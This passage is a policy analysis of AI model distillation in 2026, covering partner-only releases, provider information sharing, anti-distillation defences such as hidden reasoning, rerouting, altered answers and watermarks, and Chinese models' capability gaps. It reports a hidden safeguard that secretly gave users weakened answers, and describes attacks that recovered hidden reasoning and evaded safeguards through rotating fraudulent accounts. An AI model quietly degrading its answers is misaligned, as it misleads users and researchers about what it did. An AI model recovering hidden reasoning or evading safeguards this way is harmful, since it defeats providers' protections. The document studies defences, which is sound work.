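In an approved-partner release, customers have no access until the provider approves them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations the Mythos models for defensive security work, added roughly 150 organisations in early June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. With so few customers, a provider can vet each one individually, sign a contract with it and learn what its normal traffic looks like. It can also cut off a partner quickly. Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access immediately when the White House objected to the carrier.

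That case also shows that judging customers is uncertain even when the list is short. SK Telecom would have passed an ownership test aimed at China, but officials were worried about its parent group's interests in Chinese semiconductors. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung and SK hynix, the group's chipmaker, had received access in the same expansion. If business in the Chinese chip industry is disqualifying, it is hard to see why a phone company should be the one to lose access. Anthropic and the White House reached different conclusions about the same customer, and more data about its traffic wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

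Approval can establish who the customer is and what it has promised, but not what each of its employees will do. If 150 organisations each gave 200 employees access, 30,000 people could use the model. One of them might copy answers for somebody else, or lose a password to a hacker. High volume wouldn't necessarily reveal the leak, because a partner that scans millions of lines of code for flaws also uses the model heavily. Still, a distiller would have to corrupt or break into a particular organisation, which is much harder than buying accounts from a merchant, and it would risk losing a source it couldn't easily replace.

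Everyone outside the list is worse off. A small hospital may need to find flaws in its software as badly as a large bank does, but it is less likely to know anyone at Anthropic. The choice of partners also gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. In June, the Commerce Department showed that it could draw up such a list itself.

An approved-partner release can be temporary, which reduces these drawbacks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that even if distillation is unavoidable, releasing a model only to trusted partners at first could delay it. The delay would cover the months just after the model would otherwise have gone on sale, when a new ability is most valuable to a rival. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI say, a partners-only period for Fable would have made a real difference, though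 Lambert's doubts about the timing weaken this example.

Delaying a model's wide release may not prevent distillation, because rival American companies often have comparable models. If Anthropic limits a model to a few partners while OpenAI sells a similar one to everyone, distillers will use OpenAI's. The companies would have to delay release together, and antitrust law exists to prevent that sort of agreement among competitors.

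A provider might also hold back a model for reasons unrelated to distillation, such as waiting for its misuse filters to improve. Distillers with ordinary accounts could not query the new model during the delay, but they could still query the models already on sale. The delay would presumably end once the filters were good enough, even if the provider had become no better at recognising distillers.

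### Why companies share only some of what they see

A distiller that divides its questions among several providers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Providers can respond by sharing information with each other, and to some extent they do.

Providers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement to exchange information about ways around safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation.

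The cooperation seems narrower than this suggests. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, he said they had not discussed how to counter it at all. So a member may learn that another has seen a suspicious network, but the members haven't agreed on what to do about it.

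Their lawyers have some reason for caution, because a joint refusal by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to serve the same start-up could look like a boycott by dominant companies. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, and a distillation campaign may be over by then. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) also asked for clarity about what companies may share under export control law.

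Antitrust law may give providers an excuse not to cooperate, as well as making cooperation harder. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A provider that reports a large distillation campaign tells its competitors which of its defences failed, and perhaps which of its model's skills are worth copying.

The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose customers' records to protect its own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether that exception covers regular sharing across the industry. Changing the law wouldn't by itself release cloud companies from their privacy promises to customers.

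CNAS suggests a way for companies to compare suspicious prompts without revealing what customers wrote. Each company would convert the prompts into hashes, short codes calculated from the text, and put them in a common database. If two companies found matching or similar hashes, the same campaign might be using both their models. Technology companies already use a system like this to remove terrorist material.

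Hash matching would be harder to use against distillation than against terrorist propaganda. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, and distillers vary their prompts. A hash that stays similar for similar texts could still match them, but it reveals more about the text. Terrorist propaganda is objectionable wherever it appears, whereas a distiller's prompt may be one that a bank uses every day, so a match would be a reason to investigate the accounts behind it but not to close them.

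The forum's membership also has gaps. It doesn't include Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok models the agencies say Chinese developers distilled, or any start-ups or routing services. The forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. CNAS proposes adding American routing services.

In July, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) says it would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their responses. According to Just Security, the bill would protect companies from antitrust claims when they work together against distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security.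 If they notified the Justice Department first, companies could also agree to delay a release, which would make a joint partners-only period possible. A company using the protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the Just Security article, so their confidence that companies couldn't abuse it deserves some caution.

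The bill would protect providers only from antitrust claims, so the doubts about the Stored Communications Act and the cloud companies' contracts would probably remain. Wider sharing would also make mistakes more harmful. A start-up that one provider wrongly flags today can switch to another. If the providers acted on a common list, it could lose access to every leading American model at once, and it would need a way to find out why and appeal.

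## Can a model's answers be made less useful for training a rival?

Providers will miss some distillers, so they also try to make their models' answers less useful for training. Some of these measures work no matter who the customer is, so they can protect even answers that a distiller buys second-hand. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Checking the original users would probably not have revealed the buyer, but anything Anthropic had kept out of the answers would also have been missing from the transcripts.

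Making answers less useful for training a rival is difficult because an answer that is correct and useful to a customer is usually good training data as well. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher may want it for a paper and a distiller may want it for training, and leaving out steps makes it less useful to both. The provider has to find something to leave out that is useful for training a student model but that customers don't need.

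### Hiding the reasoning

The best part of a model's output to obscure is the reasoning it writes before it answers. The Frontier Model Forum calls this reasoning a prime target for distillers, and many customers only want the result. Claude has shown a summary of its reasoning by default since Opus 4, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of that report. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began to summarise the remarks the model makes between tool uses. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrites any such remark of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase.

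Anthropic tested these measures by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from real use. The measures clearly reduced those models' gains on tests of agentic coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

This protection causes problems for honest customers. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer reports finding that the messages Fable sent in the middle of a task were summaries written by the server. Amazon's user guide explained the practice, but customers couldn't opt out. Only the text at the end of a turn was certain to be the model's own words. This is a nuisance for anyone whose program depends on the mid-task messages, and it makes it harder to work out why the model did something wrong.

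Distillers have also recovered hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the reasoning, so the model can continue it later in a conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn these references back into the full text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Fable 5.1 now stops new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. Some honest developers presumably also edit those parts, for example to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools.

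A distiller may not need a model's hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They summarised the teacher's reasoning, then had another small model expand the summaries into approximate reasoning. Right after distillation, a student trained on the expanded summaries did worse than one trained on the original reasoning. After both students went through reinforcement learning, the difference on the harder mathematics tests almost disappeared. The results were similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

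Their explanation is that distillation only has to bring a hard problem within the student's reach, because reinforcement learning can then teach the student to solve it reliably. Earlier tests of defences, including Anthropic's, stopped before reinforcement learning, so they may overstate the protection. But all of the students had 3 billion parameters or fewer and all of the tests were in mathematics, so the finding may not hold for a large model learning to program.

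Removing the reasoning altogether protects more than summarising it. The study DistillGuard tested nine defences with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. According to its abstract, carried by OwnYourAI, only removing the reasoning made the student substantially worse at mathematics. But customers would then have even less to help them check an answer.

### Sending suspected distillers to a weaker model

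When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used classifiers to send suspected distillation requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and it told users when this happened. Through a separate safeguard, it also made Fable less effective at frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, without telling users. This hidden safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the Fable documentation that distinguishes the two safeguards.

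Fortune (2026) reported that researchers objected within hours because a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Someone comparing AI models could publish a wrong result for the same reason. Anthropic soon apologised and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, which blurs the distinction in Anthropic's own documentation. It also points out that visible safeguards may be easier to probe, since a distiller learns which requests trigger them. But a careful distiller might soon have discovered the hidden safeguard by testing Fable on problems with known answers.

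A distiller who is rerouted to the weaker model still gets answers that are good training data. In June, Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days to extract reasoning from Opus 4.8, the model to which Fable's classifiers reroute requests. Rerouting therefore protects only the capabilities that Fable has and Opus lacks.

Rerouting makes more sense for a subject that few ordinary customers ask about. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards against hacking were strict enough that Zhipu gave up trying to distil its hacking skills and turned to other models. But Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. The student model learns general reasoning from other answers and can apply it to these subjects. So a provider that blocks one subject can't be sure it has protected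 that skill.

### Limiting volume and withholding probabilities

Volume limits are simple, but distillation takes relatively few answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the distiller gets roughly 10,000 transcripts and the student model improves on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic's count for Alibaba from May through July averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At that rate a distiller could collect 10,000 transcripts in about three hours, even if each took 20 exchanges. A useful limit would have to cover all of a distiller's accounts together, so the provider would first have to link them.

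Most customers lose little when a provider withholds token probabilities. Before a model writes each word, it calculates how likely every possible next word is. A student model trained on these probabilities learns that the teacher model wrote "rapid" but gave "quick" almost the same probability, which the text alone would not show. Some honest developers use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is, and they would lose that ability.

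But the distillers in the campaigns that Anthropic describes already worked from text alone, so withholding probabilities only denies them a more efficient method.

### Altering answers so that a student learns less

A provider can also change the wording of the reasoning it shows, in the hope that customers won't mind and students will learn badly. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this as the model chooses each word. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small open model, the proxy, as a stand-in. The method has three steps:

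1. The provider works out which small change to the proxy's weights would make its test results worse fastest. It makes a second copy of the proxy with that change.
2. For each possible next word w, it compares how likely the two copies are to write it: Δ(w) = [log p_worse(w) − log p_proxy(w)] ÷ ε, where ε is the size of the change.
3. The teacher picks its next word with probability proportional to exp[log p_teacher(w) ÷ τ + λ × Δ(w)].

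Here τ controls how random the teacher's choices are, and λ controls how strongly the provider interferes. Suppose the teacher would normally be equally likely to write "so" or "thus", but the worse copy of the proxy is more likely than the original to write "thus". The teacher will then write "thus" more often. Each such choice pushes a student trained on the text slightly toward the worse copy.

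Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a Qwen proxy and a Llama student of 3 billion parameters each. The teacher could still solve 70% of the mathematics problems while training on its text left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's word choices more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The result is encouraging because the proxy and the student came from different model families, and a provider won't know which model a distiller is training.

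Accuracy doesn't measure all the ways a defence can make answers worse for customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text at settings strong enough to work. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such a defence should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

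Antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training, may not give lasting protection. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student was worse right after distillation but almost caught up with a normally distilled student after reinforcement learning. It also did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning, so the distiller still gained from the altered text. At the highest strength the damage lasted, but only because the teacher had become very bad. The teacher had just 1.5 billion parameters and the student half a billion, so the results may not hold for frontier models. Still, a provider would struggle to sell a model that had lost even 10% of its performance.

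Rewriting the reasoning after the model has finished gives much better published results. In the Trace Rewriting method, a second language model rewrites the teacher's text under an instruction to make it worse for training without changing its meaning or the final answer. The provider wants to satisfy two conditions:

- accuracy(S) − accuracy(S′) > δ
- accuracy(T) − accuracy(T′) ≤ ε

S is a student model trained on the original text, and S′ is one trained on the rewritten text. T and T′ are the teacher before and after rewriting. S′ should perform worse than S by more than a large margin δ, while T′ should perform worse than T by no more than a small margin ε.

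The provider searches for a good instruction by having another language model propose several. The provider then trains proxy students on text rewritten under each one and measures how much accuracy they lose. The language model uses these scores to propose new instructions, and the cycle repeats. The best version cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the bad reasoning more thoroughly.

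This defence comes closest to protecting a model without making it less useful, but the teacher's score counts only final answers. A customer who reads the reasoning to check a calculation or learn a method may be worse off even when the answer is right. A distiller can also discard the reasoning and use the correct answers to check the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after that stage, and they didn't test this one after that stage either.

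*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. People can easily read a conclusion before the working, but a language model writes one word at a time and struggles to produce the right conclusion before it has done the working. In a test of how much of the original survived, 90.1% of queries matched the reordered reasoning, against 7.3% for a summary. Customers keep far more of the reasoning this way, but the Trace Rewriting study describes the effect on student models as limited. A distiller who spotted the pattern could probably have a cheap model put the steps back in order.

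Distillers also filter what they collect. In mathematics they can discard every text that ends in a wrong answer, which removes some of the damage from methods that make the teacher less accurate. This filter wouldn't remove rewritten reasoning that ends in a correct answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning to make the alterations harder to notice.

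There is less evidence on whether a distiller could undo these methods by rewriting the answers. Javaheri and colleagues expect rephrasing to break subtle patterns in the text, but they base this on research into watermarks. DistillGuard found that ordinary paraphrasing by the provider barely harmed the student model, so a distiller probably loses little by paraphrasing everything. It also found that poisoned data mostly made the student less fluent in conversation and left its skill at particular tasks intact.

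### Why agent tasks and grading are hard to protect

In a long agent task, the model has to send real commands and working code to the customer's computer. A provider can summarise the model's remarks between commands, but it can't summarise the commands, and even a slightly altered command might delete the wrong file. In Anthropic's tests, student models gained less on agentic coding without the remarks. But a distiller still gets a record of what the model did at each step and whether it worked. Javaheri and colleagues expect that record, together with the summaries, to be enough for distillation, though they haven't tested it.

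Grading may be harder still, because a bare grade contains no reasoning to remove and a wrong one is useless to an honest customer. Data cleaning has a similar problem, because the customer is paying for the cleaned document itself. Zhipu used Claude for both grading and data cleaning. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and most of them were used to clean text that Zhipu had already distilled.

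A provider can still try to leave a trace in the scores it gives a student model's answers. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes scores that steer the student toward a recognisable form of answer and way of solving problems, even though it never receives an answer from the teacher model. The trace remained detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than that training did.

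### Marking answers to identify a student later

A watermark may help prove that distillation happened, though it doesn't prevent it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the one the company is introducing. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words that fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a long text follows the resulting pattern.

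A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's word preferences. Researchers call a watermark with this effect "radioactive". *TextSeal* (2026) tests for it by giving the student the start of a passage and recording the word it predicts next, then repeating this along the whole passage. A student that learned from watermarked text should favour the same words as the watermark's key. The test ignores words that already appeared in the passage, because the student could be copying them.

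The signal can be very strong. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites earlier work that detected it with p-values below 10⁻³⁰, so a model that had never seen the marked text would almost never show a signal this strong by chance. The p-values were this low even when the teacher model was closed and the test questions differed from the training data.

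However, watermarking doesn't make text less useful for training a student model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) distilled a 14-billion-parameter model into 3-billion-parameter students, and those trained on watermarked reasoning did as well in mathematics as one trained on unmarked reasoning. A watermark therefore deters only distillers who fear the consequences if someone detects it.

It is less clear how well watermarks survive in a realistic campaign. *MarkTune* (2025) found that one survived when the teacher and student were both 7-billion-parameter Llama models, but left open whether it would survive with a smaller student. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark, but a complete rewrite will. A distiller could have another model rewrite everything before training on it, losing little except some computing time. Code also carries less of the watermark than most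 text, because changing a word often breaks the program, and coding is one of the skills distillers want most.

The Trace Rewriting study hides its mark in the content of the reasoning. The rewriting model inserts an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target. The provider later gives the trigger to a suspected student model and checks whether it responds with the target. This took few questions and produced almost no false alarms. It also works when the student is a closed model, since the provider needs only a customer's access. However, honest customers also receive reasoning with an irrelevant association in it.

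Even a clear match would not prove fraud. Anthropic's watermark shows that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not which customer asked for it, and the developer may have obtained the text second-hand. Account records would make the match much stronger evidence. It could help answer the American critics who object to penalising a company on its competitor's word, if someone other than that competitor could run the test.

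### Could an export licence require these measures?

BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, so in principle it could let a provider serve foreign customers only if the provider hides the model's reasoning or marks its answers. This would avoid the main harm of the June order, because legitimate customers would keep access to the model. But it would work only if answering a question counts as an export, which is disputed, because otherwise the provider wouldn't need a licence.

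The nearest American precedent is the end of the June order, which followed Anthropic's work with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic has since proposed scoring ways around a model's safeguards by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and find. A rule on distillation would need its own measure. BIS could have a testing body train a standard student model on 10,000 of a model's transcripts, put the student through reinforcement learning and set a limit on how much it may improve. The test would be expensive for large students, and a model that passed with one student might fail with another.

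A rule that required a particular technique would probably go out of date quickly. Anthropic was already hiding Claude's reasoning when Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover it. A rule that required a particular result would last longer, but it might push providers to make their models' answers worse until they met the requirement. Requiring altered answers seems the hardest option to justify, because the protection is uncertain and researchers objected strongly to answers that were secretly weakened.

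Javaheri and colleagues expect customers to prefer a better model over a better-protected one, so a provider that acts alone may lose business. A licence condition could address this by binding every American provider equally. But Chinese developers of open-weight models would not have to comply, and could advertise that their customers see all of the reasoning.

A duty to mark answers would be the easiest to impose, because the European Union already has one. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required providers that serve its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. An American condition meant for foreign customers might well spread to Americans in the same way. That would matter little to them if the condition were an invisible watermark, but more if it were hiding the model's reasoning.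 Anthropic announced the watermark on 14 August, starting with future models, so the answers it says Chinese developers collected through July don't carry it, and a later rule can't add it to them.

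## Have the restrictions of 2026 slowed Chinese developers?

Better safeguards have probably delayed at least one Chinese model, but public test scores showed no slowdown by early December 2026. The best Chinese open-weight models were then about three months behind the best American models in general ability and roughly five to seven months behind in hacking, and neither gap had clearly grown during the year.

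### The delays reported in November

On 26 November Reuters reported that Zhipu (Z.ai) was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month. In the version in The Business Times, one anonymous source familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu now hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same source said that new American rules on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

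Moonshot forecasts a year or more between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing, but that delay would come from losing access to chips rather than from limits on distillation. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that safeguards had slowed its distillation work but gave no estimate of how much.

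Neither company has confirmed any of this. People close to a delayed model have a reason to blame someone else for the delay. But these sources also admitted that the two companies depend on distilling models whose owners forbid it, and such an embarrassing admission makes their account more believable than an ordinary excuse.

The timing suggests that chips did not cause the original delay. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, and a model due out that month should have finished most of its training by then. If the account is accurate, safeguards and any other problems delayed Zhipu by a month or two, and the chip rule could delay it by at least as long again. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model behind Zhipu's GLM-5.4, and a project that big can easily run late for ordinary engineering reasons.

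Zhipu released GLM-5.4 three days before the Reuters story and says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, Zhipu's customers have lost less than the missed date suggests.

Constantin reports that Moonshot responded to the safeguards by starting to distill models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Four weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek model both benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). If both stories are right, Moonshot obtained enough answers from a leading OpenAI model to improve its own flagship in October, but by late November found OpenAI's models too much trouble to rely on. In that case,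 the safeguards hindered Moonshot but still left it with strong models to distill.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Alibaba and ByteDance were not the only Chinese developers renting American chips abroad. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

The November rule requires an export licence to ship American chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a certain amount of computing. Cornelißen puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

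Staying below that limit could seriously hinder the training of a new flagship model, but it leaves plenty of computing for the imitation stage of distillation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so 750 of them would manage about 3 × 10¹⁷. At that speed, it would take about five months to repeat the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, which is now an old model. Training a student of R1's size on all 28.8 million exchanges from the first Alibaba campaign would take only two and a half days.

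Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. Constantin reports that the company is trying harder to rent computing in Europe and intends to turn to chip companies in China. Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The Business Times reports that some data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. But the rule was one week old when Reuters published its story, so claims about its effect on Chinese models are still forecasts.

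### How far behind the best Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes the best open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

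The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open-weight model, so it is fairer to compare models at their release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In the roughly 100 days between the release of Kimi K3's weights and K3.1 Pro's, the best Chinese score covered about 131 days of earlier American progress (95 + 100 − 64). Moonshot was catching up while American providers were tightening their safeguards.

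Customers could use K3.1 Pro before its weights came out. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot began selling access on 23 October. Using that date would cut the gap at release to 52 days. On a different Artificial Analysis index, the model scored 55 that day, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Raschka's measure leaves out Chinese models whose weights are not public, so it could make China look further behind than it is. It also leaves out models that developers on either side haven't released.

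The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index, the smallest gap it records. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

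Much of the disagreement probably comes from how familiar the models are with the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind when the test data is public and eight to ten months behind when it is private. Distillation could produce this pattern if it mostly teaches a student model to handle well-known kinds of question, as Epoch AI suspected of the Qwen models that learned from R1. Ordinary training aimed at popular tests could also produce it. Either way, an index built largely on public tests may overstate how capable Chinese models are, though it can still show whether they are catching up or falling further behind.

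Old tests also can't show a gap once every good model passes them. The research firm SemiAnalysis addresses this by dividing the history of open models into eras and looking at the benchmarks that defined the best models in each.

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, up from three in one of its earlier estimates. The gap in points grew from about 7 to 8. This small increase came before the June order and the November rule.

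### The gap in hacking

Hacking deserves a separate measure because it prompted the June order and providers guard it more strictly than ordinary coding. The most detailed public test of a Chinese model is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

In one test, the evaluators gave each model recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far it got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it about half the time.

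The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

The evaluators called these results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from the browser test alone, which makes the estimate less certain than those for other models. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The simulated network had no defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

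In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then did much better than its predecessor. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held". Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on the easiest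 network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. On a harder version Kimi succeeded once and Mythos never did. Neither broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. With so few successes, the test could miss a large difference in ability between Kimi and Mythos.

The table lists the estimates in order. They come from different tests, so a change from one row to the next may reflect only a change of test.

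| When | Chinese model | What the test covers | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | General ability | 9.8 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Most of 2025 | Leading open-weight models | Hacking | 6–10 | AISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 2.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 | dig.watch, from CAISI |
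| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General ability | 3.1 | Raschka |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2.1 | Raschka |
| Early December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3.1 | Raschka |
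| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 | AISI |

A model that trails by half a year can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It built them by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. A restriction that holds the gap steady gives defenders some warning, but the models that anyone can download still become more capable.

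### What the restrictions can explain

Providers improved their safeguards, the Commerce Department restricted overseas computing, Chinese engineers got better at building models, and American developers released stronger ones, all at about the same time. Each change should have somewhat different effects.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' safeguards | Developers that distil heavily fall behind, more in long coding tasks and new abilities than in skills they can learn from public data | Zhipu's delay fits; Moonshot's progress in coding does not |
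| The November chip rule | Delays begin after 19 November and are worst for very large models and companies that rent chips abroad | Forecasts only |
| Better Chinese engineering | Chinese models gain on every kind of test, including private ones | Gains on public indexes and in hacking, but a larger gap on private tests |
| A faster American frontier | Chinese models keep improving at their old pace but fall further behind | Claude Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend, but the gap in months hardly changed |

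The prediction about coding is the easiest to check. A developer without a strong teacher should struggle more with long agentic tasks than with subjects that have many worked examples online. Yet in July Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the Frontend Code Arena, which compares models' coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). K3.1 Pro, the same model with further post-training, made particularly large improvements in repeated coding, tool use and debugging, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

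This is evidence that the safeguards had not worked by October. It can't show what would happen if they did work, because Moonshot reportedly still had GPT-6 Astra as a teacher. If anything, it slightly supports the view that distillation matters, since the skills that improved most are the ones distillers want most. But reinforcement learning on programming tasks would improve the same skills, and Moonshot has not published enough detail to show how much each contributed.

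Hacking comes closer to testing what happens when teacher models refuse to help. Anthropic says its safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills, and Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness, which is plausible because a student model can't imitate answers its teacher refuses to give. But the hacking gap was wider in 2025, before most of the new safeguards, and K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 despite them. Blocking a subject seems to have delayed Chinese developers by months at most.

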